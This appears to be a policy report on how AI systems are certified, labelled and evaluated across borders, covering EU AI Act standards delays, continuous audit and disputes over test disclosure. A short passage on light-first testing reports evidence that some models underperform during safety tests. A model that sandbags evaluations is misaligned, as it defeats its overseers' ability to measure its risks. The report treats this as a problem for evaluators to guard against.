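The report and Appia share ideas and people. Co-author Craig Shank is now Appia's executive director, Dawson is another co-author, and Google's charitable arm funded the work. The report declares no conflicts of interest. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but they mean Appia's similar plan shouldn't count as independent support for it.

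Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something smaller, a "nutrition label" that software can read and that travels with the AI system. It would cover three subjects:

- **bias**, with at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people;
- **energy**, including the energy used in the final training run and in answering under standard conditions;
- **data provenance**, meaning where the training data came from and what restrictions apply to its use.

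If a smaller model was trained using a larger one, its label would link to the larger model's label, so a buyer could trace energy use back along the supply chain.

The proposed labels cover energy, data and fairness, but not wrong doses. The comparison with food labels roughly works for energy and data, but it works less well for fairness because companies choose the measure. Suppose a tool selects patients for follow-up calls, and 50 of 100 older patients need one, compared with 20 of 100 younger patients. A tool that selects exactly the right people has a perfect score on equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups. On disparate impact, which compares selection rates, it scores only 0.4, because it selects 20% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. Two accurate labels could therefore give opposite impressions of the same tool. Wasi and colleagues would have companies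 document their choice of measure, so a careful reader could at least spot the difference.

Wasi and colleagues also compare their label with ISO 27001, the information security management standard that helped companies put European privacy law into practice. They concede that ISO 27001 governs how an organisation works, whereas their label would have to describe how a product behaves.

Their best precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty because the US government required it from suppliers. A health ministry could do the same for AI by asking for a label in every tender. For the Kenyan hospital, the most useful line on the label might be the version of the Canadian model inside the tool, because it would show when old test results no longer applied.

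### What if the model changes before the certificate expires?

A certificate for a management system usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Models change much more often. If the Canadian company updates its model every two months, and each update has an independent 5% chance of breaking something the certifier checked, the chance of at least one such failure is about 26% within a year and 60% within three. The Singaporean firm may not know that one has happened. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a model outside the system owner's control, which undermines the assumption that anyone can freeze a certified system.

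This objection is serious for certificates of an AI system's behaviour, but much less so for ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can replace its model and still manage its work in the same way. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) also has clauses on special audits and on suspending or withdrawing certificates, so certifiers can act before the three years are over. But a management certificate lasts longer because it covers less of what the hospital wants to know.

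The hospital could insist on a fixed version of the model. This is easy if the weights are public and the tool runs on the hospital's own computers. Otherwise, it depends on the supplier. Freezing the model keeps the test results relevant, but the hospital would miss any fixes in later versions.

#### Continuous audit

Lee and colleagues would keep the evidence up to date instead. They start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The hospital's safety case might include a claim that fewer than 0.5% of letters contain a wrong dose, evidence from 600 checked letters, and an argument that those letters represent the rest. One set of software tools would update the case as new test results arrive, a second would help a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a registry would store each approved version. A new version of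 the model would prompt a review of every claim that relied on the old one.

Monitoring finds problems only after they occur, though. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 0.2% to 2%, and the hospital checks 20 of the 100 letters it sends each day. It would have to check about 150 letters, which would take seven to eight days, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then it would have produced around 15 wrong letters. A fixed set of test letters, run before the hospital accepts an update, would catch some of these faults earlier. The hospital needs both the test set and monitoring, since the test set will miss problems that its designers didn't anticipate.

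Continuous audit is also difficult across borders. A Canadian auditor may have no right to read Kenyan patients' letters, so someone in Kenya would probably have to check them and send only the totals. The Canadian auditor would then have to trust the local checker, a problem accreditation is meant to solve.

Computer hardware could help the hospital with a narrower question, whether today's model is the one the laboratory tested. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took on TRACE, an open specification for evidence about AI systems as they run, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII. It relies on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it is running so that someone elsewhere can check it. The hospital could use such a record to confirm that the model is the same, but not that the dose was right.

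#### Singapore's approach

Singapore is using its Global AI Assurance Sandbox to try out assurance on applications in real use. According to the AI Verify Foundation, speakers at an event in Singapore in April 2026, including one from Changi General Hospital, discussed the sandbox's early lessons. They talked about how to keep tests rigorous but practical, and about cooperation between the organisations that use AI and those that test it. The foundation's account doesn't include test results or mention any arrangement for other countries to accept them.

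The sandbox is most useful for working out what a test of a real application should contain. A Kenyan hospital could use a Singaporean hospital's test procedure and still take its own measurements.

#### Expiry by event

A certificate for the letter-writing tool could also name the model version, instructions, database, languages and type of patient it covers, and lapse when any of these changes, not only on a set date. MLCommons, which grades chatbots for safety, already treats a changed chatbot as untested. That rule would make certification very expensive if applied strictly to a tool that changes every few weeks, so the certifier would need to decide in advance which changes need a full test and which need a short one.

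A new letterhead might need no test. A new model version might need a test on 300 standard letters, which would have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in 1% of letters but only a 26% chance if the error occurs in 0.1%. A new language would need the full test. Certifiers in different countries would have to use the same list of changes, or a certificate could lapse in Singapore but remain valid in Kenya.

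## What happens when a law depends on standards that are not ready?

Appia's specifications and the standards under the EU AI Act are both voluntary. But a company that follows the Act's standards gains a legal advantage, and some of the Act's obligations are hard to apply without them. The EU set a date for those obligations before the standards existed. In July 2026, with no standard ready for legal use, it postponed the obligations.

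### What does a presumption of conformity give a company?

The retailer's chatbot would probably face only light duties under the Act, such as telling customers they are talking to an AI. The Act is much stricter about high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applications must, among other things, run a quality management system and ensure that the tool has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify a number for that level.

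If the company follows a harmonised standard on accuracy, regulators have to presume that the tool meets the accuracy requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities would then have to prove that the tool doesn't comply. Without a standard, the company can still comply, but it has to make its own case that the tool is accurate enough. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

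The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to requirements in the Act. Following a standard on record-keeping wouldn't protect the company if its tool ranked people badly.

Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products instead of hiring an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer also applies standards, or "common specifications" adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer can't use this option, however good its own tests are.

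### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request in May 2023 and replaced it two years later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas:

- risk management;
- the quality and governance of datasets;
- logging, meaning the records a system keeps of its own operation;
- information for users;
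- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- quality management by providers, the companies that supply AI systems;
- conformity assessment.

Where applicable, the standards should include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They should require providers to choose suitable measures of accuracy, declare the results and check that the measures are reliable. The Commission uses "accuracy" to mean the ability to do the intended task, and it warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. If 40 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the hiring tool rejects everyone, its statistical accuracy is 96% because it is right about 960 people, but it has failed to find any of the suitable applicants.

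The Commission asked for measures and levels for particular kinds of AI system only "where justified", so even a complete set of standards might leave companies to choose their own pass marks.

### Two missed deadlines and one standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request |
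| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the standards, had a difficult start. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act entered into force, so the experts began writing standards for a law that could still change. The Commission did not update the request until almost 11 months after the Act entered into force, and then allowed just under ten weeks for the work, a deadline nobody can have expected CEN and CENELEC to meet. They had two months to submit a revised work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the finished standards were due.

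The emergency measures were more realistic. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of experts already active in the work, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed JTC 21 for the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025. On the second day, the Commission proposed postponing the obligations that depended on those standards.

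EN 18286 was the only one of the standards to reach legal use by late October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it harmonised in July, but companies couldn't claim the presumption of conformity until the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates that publication to October. The other standards were still under development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, last updated on 21 October.

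The hiring company can use EN 18286 to organise its documents, its development process and its controls over the life of the tool. It can't use the standard to show that the tool ranks people accurately, because JTC 21 hasn't finished the standards that cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

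The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk obligations were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

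Missing standards were a main reason for the delay, but the EU also cited late guidance and countries that had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. The 2026 date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready.

The Commission originally proposed a flexible start. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that obligations for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. For products, the interval would have been 12 months. The EU eventually adopted the latest dates possible under that proposal. If the Commission had confirmed availability in January 2027, the hiring company would have had to comply in July. Now it has until 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

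Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive to stall, because under the flexible version a company could have gained time by prolonging arguments in the standards committee. But the obligations may again take effect before the standards are ready.

The hiring company could also postpone compliance by launching early. If it lawfully sells one unit before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption won't last long if the company often redesigns its tool, but it gives the company a reason to leave an old design unchanged.

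The Omnibus also creates more work for the standards bodies, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The legislators want these standards to build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, but only one of those existed in October 2026.

### Why Europe didn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which was already available, would probably have been quicker. The Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts, but only if the texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21 developed EN 18286 instead.

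The two approaches even define "risk" differently. The Act defines it as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally considers in relation to its own objectives.

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 40 qualified disabled applicants a year. The company expects two of them to complain, at a cost of €5,000 each, and a repair would cost €60,000. A manager who looked only at the company's objectives might leave the fault unrepaired. Under the Act, the harm to all 40 people counts, even if none of them learns why they were rejected.

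Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 also assess how their AI affects people, but they have more freedom to decide what to do about the findings. The Act sets requirements for the product, and a company can't waive them just because a repair is expensive.

BSI pointed out a practical gap in a July 2026 presentation. Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, requires a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, provides one. The gap is real, though BSI sells certification and may benefit if companies need another standard. Smith explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the Act's obligations.

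JTC 21 did reuse international texts elsewhere. It took up ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, as a European draft, and CEN and CENELEC are handling ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, in parallel with ISO. The draft of EN 18286 included annexes that map it to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, so a company that already uses either can see what it still has to do. Countries can probably agree on a log format or a way of calculating precision more easily than on how much harm is acceptable. If so, Europe will be able to reuse more of ISO's work on testing than on managing risk.

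### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act places separate obligations on developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the retailer's chatbot. The AI Office was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

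By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Instead, it points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that they can sign and use to show how they comply. The Omnibus confirms that the Code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity, so signing it offers weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard would.

Under the Code, evaluations have to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but there is no common benchmark that every developer must run. A developer therefore has to produce evidence that its own tests are sound. Suppose it reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking puzzles:

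| Property | Question | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Does the score reflect the model's ability, or a fault in the test? | Checks for leaked puzzles and broken software; enough attempts to rule out luck |
| External validity | Does the result hold outside the test? | Reasons to think the puzzles resemble real computer networks, and that the model had the tools an attacker would have |
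| Reproducibility | Would another team get a similar result? | The model version, code, prompts, settings and full logs |

The Network's July 2026 guide tells testers to record much of this evidence. The Code also requires the developer to state who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division of these roles as the part of that commitment most in need of clarification, and offers a checklist for it.

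As with ISO's planned guidance on chatbots, two developers could both meet these requirements with different puzzles, and the AI Office couldn't tell from their scores which model was better at hacking. The advantage of letting developers choose their own tests is that they can replace one as soon as models master it, without waiting for a committee. The AI Office could still let them choose while asking all of them to run one small common test as well.

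### Is consensus too slow, or is this the price of legal force?

The Commission first cited a standard nearly 41 months after its first request. The ITU approved its benchmark standard for foundation models in nine months. A critic could reasonably conclude that European committees reach consensus too slowly for AI, and that by the time they finish a standard, people will no longer use the systems it describes.

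The comparison with the ITU is a little unfair, though, because its Recommendation has no comparable legal effect. Once the Commission cites a European standard, an authority that suspects a hiring tool of discrimination has to overcome a presumption in the company's favour. On this view, the delay results from giving a standard that legal force. Companies, trade unions and governments have good reason to argue over individual clauses, and the Commission has to check the text against the law before citing it.

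That explanation is convincing for risk management and human oversight, where a standard's wording affects how well the law protects people, but less so for logging. A logging standard settles few questions about rights, and JTC 21 had an international text to work from, yet the Commission still hadn't cited a logging standard by late October 2026. The EU's timetable also explains part of the delay, since the Commission requested standards before the law was final.

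A small group of established experts can finish a draft sooner, but newcomers then have less chance to influence it. Outsiders can't easily follow the work either, because unfinished drafts are confidential, as the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) notes. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of this process and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026. The public has a stronger claim to see the finished texts, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards.

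Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the problem is the Act itself, which demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. Finished standards would make the obligations clearer and cheaper to meet, but they wouldn't resolve Raposo's objection to what the Act demands.

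## Why do experts still disagree about how to build and report shared tests?

Europe's standards committees now have later deadlines, but experts still disagree about what a good test looks like. They agree on much of the basic practice and disagree mostly when two goals conflict, such as openness and security. In February 2026 the Network published five questions that its members and the AI industry had left open in San Diego: whether tests need a model of how harm would occur, what to test first, what to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. By July the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had published answers on priorities, disclosure and whole systems.

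### Agreement on paper, gaps in practice

The Evals-Consensus project uses the Delphi method to find which practices people in the field already accept. In this method, participants typically rate proposals separately, see how the whole group answered, and then rate the proposals again, which makes it harder for one well-known participant to sway the others. In two rounds, four stakeholder groups agreed on 27 practices.

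AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter, described the project at its start as in effect a preregistered protocol. Preregistration is useful here because organisers who chose the threshold for agreement after seeing the votes could make the list longer or shorter. A practice with 72% support, for example, would pass under a 70% rule but not under a 75% rule.

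Experts disagreed about several things, and one of the main ones was readiness checks that outsiders can verify. For example, a laboratory might have to show that its AI judge agrees with human graders before it tests the retailer's chatbot. The retailer would no longer have to rely on the laboratory's assurance, but the laboratory would have to pay for the check and let outsiders inspect its preparations.

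The project launched its guidance after a public consultation, and individuals and organisations from around the world signed an accompanying statement, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain and use evaluations and report their results. The February newsletter had invited readers to volunteer, so the participants may have been keener on shared rules than the field as a whole.

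Published results fall well short of such guidance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 101,843 results (101,955 according to the paper's introduction) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They combined a community database of results with automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks and public data about models, then counted what was missing. They ran no tests themselves.

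| What they counted | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Basic settings reported where a developer and an outsider published paired results | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the fields |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
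| Groups of results from several organisations that diverged by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The 96.5% sounds slightly worse than it is because a result counts even if only one setting, such as the temperature, is missing. Software gathered the records and may have missed settings that developers disclosed in unusual places. The 51.9% covers only the small minority of cases in which more than one organisation reported a result, and those may not be typical. The comparison between developers and outsiders is the most informative because it uses paired reports. Developers published none of their own settings, although they know them best.

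Benchmark labels can also mislead. For instance, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" is actually a score on MATH-500, a smaller set of questions drawn from that benchmark. An Evaluation Card makes such differences visible by tracing each score through five levels, from the family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at Evals-Consensus, also discusses unclear reporting as a common failure. Manheim is one of Reuel's many co-authors, so the two diagnoses are not entirely independent.

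### How rigid should a report template be?

The participants in San Diego thought a template could help, but they couldn't agree on how much freedom it should leave.

Most published proposals lean towards flexibility. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, map the parts of an evaluation, such as the task, the system under test and the metric, without prescribing a format or an order of steps. Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed cards because earlier forms, which evaluators had to fill in by hand, never caught on widely. Canada's institute also wants templates to stay flexible. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), the institute concedes that closer alignment makes results easier to compare but warns that a rigid format can encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

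Laboratories could game a reporting template. For example, if it included a yes-or-no question about whether people had checked the AI judge, a laboratory that had read five of 12,000 answers could truthfully tick "yes". A stricter question about how many answers people had read would work better. Flexibility also has drawbacks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that mixed reporting formats and settings make models hard to compare.

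The figures from Evaluation Cards support a short compulsory section, because many developers will leave out basic settings if all of them are optional. A template could require details that the Network's July guide already tells laboratories to record, such as the model version and settings, and leave the rest of the report to the evaluator. Results on a new kind of agent would then need only a few common fields.

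### Does a test need a theory of harm?

Some evaluators start with a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to harm. Companies that build advanced models often use a version of this approach. They imagine a harm, identify an ability that a model would probably acquire before it could cause that harm, and choose a simpler task to stand in for the ability. If the model manages the task, they are supposed to stop and add safeguards. The method works only if the warning comes early enough and the simpler task is a good proxy for the dangerous ability.

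*A call for better risk modelling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that risk models should shape the design of evaluations. They also help people set thresholds and judge whether safeguards are good enough. Using risk models this way would fill a gap in the Paris Declaration, whose signers promised a common evaluation framework without shared limits.

Biology shows why the theory affects the choice of test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has planned a working group on biological evaluations that will separate the risk that AI lowers the barriers for people with little expertise from the risk that it extends what experts can already do. A test built around a beginner's questions could find a large effect on beginners and completely miss the effect on experts.

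The participants in San Diego also noted that many evaluations don't measure risk. For example, a retailer can test which model applies its refund policy correctly without a theory of catastrophic risk.

Even when the subject is harm, a risk model adds guesses to a measurement. If the retailer's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, one in 10,000 is with someone who wants another customer's address, and the chatbot gives it out 5% of the time, the retailer should expect five leaks a year. If the rate is one conversation in 1,000 instead, it should expect 50. A laboratory can measure the 5% quite well, but somebody has to estimate how many people will ask.

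It therefore seems best to publish a shared test's measured rate separately from the assumptions about users. A regulator in another country could then keep the 5% and use its own estimate of how many people would try.

### What should a small laboratory test first?

The French institute, INESIA, gave advice on how to set priorities. According to UK AISI's summary, it said an evaluator should first establish what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. The evaluator should then run light tests, go deeper only where those tests find a signal, and report the limitations clearly.

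This would save the retailer some money. If its contract ties it to one vendor for another year, carefully comparing that vendor with a rival would change nothing, but a test for leaked addresses might lead the retailer to switch off the link to the order database.

Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) similarly propose that EU policy reserve the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a set capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The EU's AI Office and its research service have since co-authored an article on how evaluations can inform people about risk without overburdening developers. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough is not straightforward.

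Starting with a light test can miss serious problems, since a few prompts often won't reveal rare failures. The model may also interfere with the screening. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, cites evidence that some models are beginning to underperform during safety tests, according to AI Evaluation Digest. A model that did this on the light test would never be given the thorough one.

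A small random sample of the models that pass the first stage should therefore still get the full evaluation. That would show how often the light test misses something, with much less work than testing every model fully.

INESIA's advice works better for one client making one decision than for international comparisons. A hospital in Kenya and a bank in Norway that followed it would reasonably drop different tests and have few results in common.

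### What can a laboratory keep secret?

Other laboratories need the method, and ideally the questions, to repeat a test. But a good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a report on a successful jailbreak can show other attackers how to carry it out. This conflict hardly arises for public benchmarks of harmless skills, apart from the risk that the questions end up in training data.

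Canada's answer is openness by default with "selective disclosure". Its minimum for every report largely matches the Network's earlier advice, with the addition of any conflicts of interest. ISED would then vary the detail by audience. For a test of whether a chatbot helps people break into computers, that might work as follows:

| Audience | What it might receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The overall result, how experts wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps some invented examples |
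| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | Some of the real questions and successful attacks, under controls |
| The chatbot's developer | The weaknesses in detail, so that it can fix them |

The Canadian institute would also hold back a large part of ordinary test sets. It argues that keeping a few questions secret is not enough, because a developer could use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions for training.

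Experts disagree about that default even for harmless material. AI Evaluation Digest calls for evaluators to release results question by question, in as much detail as possible, so that others can reuse them. The same issue describes a paper that uses game theory to argue nearly the opposite. It argues that private tests with randomly chosen content push developers to improve their models broadly, because they can't prepare for a known list. The two positions are partly compatible, since an evaluator could release every answer to questions it has retired and none to those still in use.

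Selective disclosure solves much of the problem, because readers can judge whether the design was sensible and the sample large enough, and the developer can repair faults before attackers learn of them. But an outsider still can't repeat the test or find a mistake in the answer key. Invented examples don't help with this, since the evaluator picks them.

It is also unclear who counts as trusted. The Canadian institute mentions members of the Network as suitable recipients, but China and most other countries are not members. Even specialists who work together may share very little. NTI's working group will study how well biological evaluations measure what they are meant to, but its members will not exchange benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or model weights. They can compare methods, but they would not discover that a tenth of the answers in someone's secret test were wrong.

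A limited inspection could reveal whether many of a test's answers are wrong. If 10% of the answers in a 500-question test were wrong, a visiting laboratory that read 50 randomly chosen questions would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no mistakes. The host would have to trust the visitor with 50 dangerous questions, which is difficult but easier than handing over all 500.

As under the Paris Declaration, the party holding the results would usually decide which of them are sensitive, and an embarrassing result can look very like a dangerous one. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations addressed this in an open letter on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they ask that such evaluators:

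- keep full editorial control;
- have no other significant business with the company;
- accept no payment that depends on the findings;
- be open about their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms of the evaluation.

They also want each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. A regulator abroad would still be relying on evaluators it hadn't chosen, but it would at least hear about their disagreements.

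### How do you compare whole systems?

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, published on 8 July 2026, deals with systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. It gives an example close to the retailer's problem. A general model that makes something up may state a false historical fact, whereas a customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it hasn't.

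The institute advises evaluators to test the product as its users will experience it, through the same interface and with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations. It also recommends using prompts that resemble real use and keeping the test away from live accounts.

How a test should be scored depends on how much freedom the system has. If the retailer's agent must look up an order, check the date and then pay the customer, the tester can check that it followed those steps in sequence. If the agent may choose its own route, that check would fail some good work, so the tester should look at whether the right customer received the right amount.

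There is no universal pass mark, so the institute suggests two substitutes. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the developer must fix them and test again. For other failures, the evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, human staff or similar products. An agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong might be acceptable if staff get 4% wrong, but the developer would have to fix one that reveals a customer's address.

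Both substitutes are practical, but each has a weakness. A developer that repairs a fault and reruns the same prompts may have fixed the fault only for those prompts, so the second test needs new ones. Comparison with a previous version can mislead because almost any successor looks good next to a poor one.

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on real products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, drawn from Singapore and eight other places.

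Tests like these suit a product better than a model benchmark does, but they don't make products easier to compare. If each of the 17 organisations gets a test designed for its own product, a buyer can't rank the products. The institute lists comparability as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards that don't oversimplify. It also wants benchmarks for particular sectors, which seems like the better approach. A bank's loan assistant and a shop's refund agent are too different to compare on one score, but a test could give two refund agents the same 500 customers' messages and the same imitation order database.

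### Fix the questions or fix the method?

A benchmark becomes less useful when its questions leak, when developers tune their models to it, or when models become too good at it. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues used the example of GPT-5, which scored 99.4% on MATH-500, or about three mistakes in 500 questions. A rival with five mistakes might be just as good. If the answer key had five errors, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 99.0%, so a score of 99.4% would be suspicious.

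New benchmarks keep arriving, but a test that is hard when a committee writes it into a standard may be too easy by the time the standard is approved. *Agents' Last Exam*, from a group at Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks that experts contributed from 55 areas of computer-based work. AI Evaluation Digest reports that even the best agents passed only about a quarter of them in June 2026. An ISO project that began that month could take until mid-2029 to reach the approval stage within ISO's time limit, and nobody knows whether the tasks will still separate good agents from poor ones by then.

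If a standard specified the exact test questions, flaws in them would be harder to correct. Google DeepMind researchers found about 740 near-duplicates in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, including 78 questions that appear under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine". A model that answers a duplicated question correctly gets credit twice. A benchmark's maintainers can remove duplicates quickly, but a committee would have to formally amend the standard.

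The usual reply is that standards should fix the test methods and let others choose the questions. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) makes a related legal argument that AI governance needs continuing evaluation grounded in law, because static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world. On that view, a law or standard would set out how often to test and what evidence to collect, while the questions would change over time.

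Test methods stay useful longer than test questions, but they also become outdated. OpenAI recently showed that testers can often replay recorded conversations and have a model write the next turn, without building a complete simulated environment. If a committee had made the simulated environment compulsory a year earlier, its standard would have ruled out this cheaper method. It is safer to require evidence that a test environment predicts real behaviour than to prescribe the environment.

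Without common questions, two firms could also follow the same method and still report different results, as they could under ISO's planned guidance on chatbots. Committees could avoid both problems by publishing a lasting standard for the method and letting a separate body issue a new edition of the questions each year. To make scores comparable across editions, that body could run a few models with fixed weights on both the old and new questions. If these models averaged 80% on the old edition and 70% on the new one, readers would know that a newer model's 75% on the new edition was not a decline from last year's 78% on the old one. The adjustment would be rough for models much stronger than the reference models, so the body would have to add stronger ones from time to time.

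Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, thinks governments can make progress on these matters without first agreeing on regulation. The article appeared on the OECD's website on 31 July, though the views are Tiedrich's own. Tiedrich observes that the EU, China and the United States have chosen different policies, but that experts across jurisdictions increasingly agree that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in use. Countries could share better tests even if some made them compulsory and others left them voluntary.

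Tiedrich also expects better evaluation to make AI cheaper to operate, which could make trustworthy systems more affordable and easier to obtain. Companies' savings will depend partly on whether regulators accept each other's results.

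## Which interests of states and companies stand in the way?

Even if governments and companies settled all of these technical questions, they could still refuse to accept each other's results, because whoever controls a test gains something from it. The United States and China compete to write international standards. Countries with few evaluators may have to rely on foreign tests designed for other users. Companies that build advanced models know the most about testing them but also have the most to lose from a bad result.

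### The United States and China

The US government wants companies to lead the development of AI standards and the standards to stay voluntary. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST.

There is a good case for this voluntary approach. Developers can replace a faulty voluntary test within weeks, whereas legal duties that depend on a committee's standards can be held up when those standards are late, as Europe's were. Other countries can also adopt part of a voluntary method without taking on American law.

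President Trump kept to this approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the order creates a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials choose the models through a classified process. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

The order doesn't directly mention testing, though, and it gives NIST only a consultative role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with the last three, announced in May, cover evaluations before release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the order's 30 days would be used for CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

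The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While it remains unpublished, foreign laboratories can learn little from it and nobody abroad can adopt its methods.

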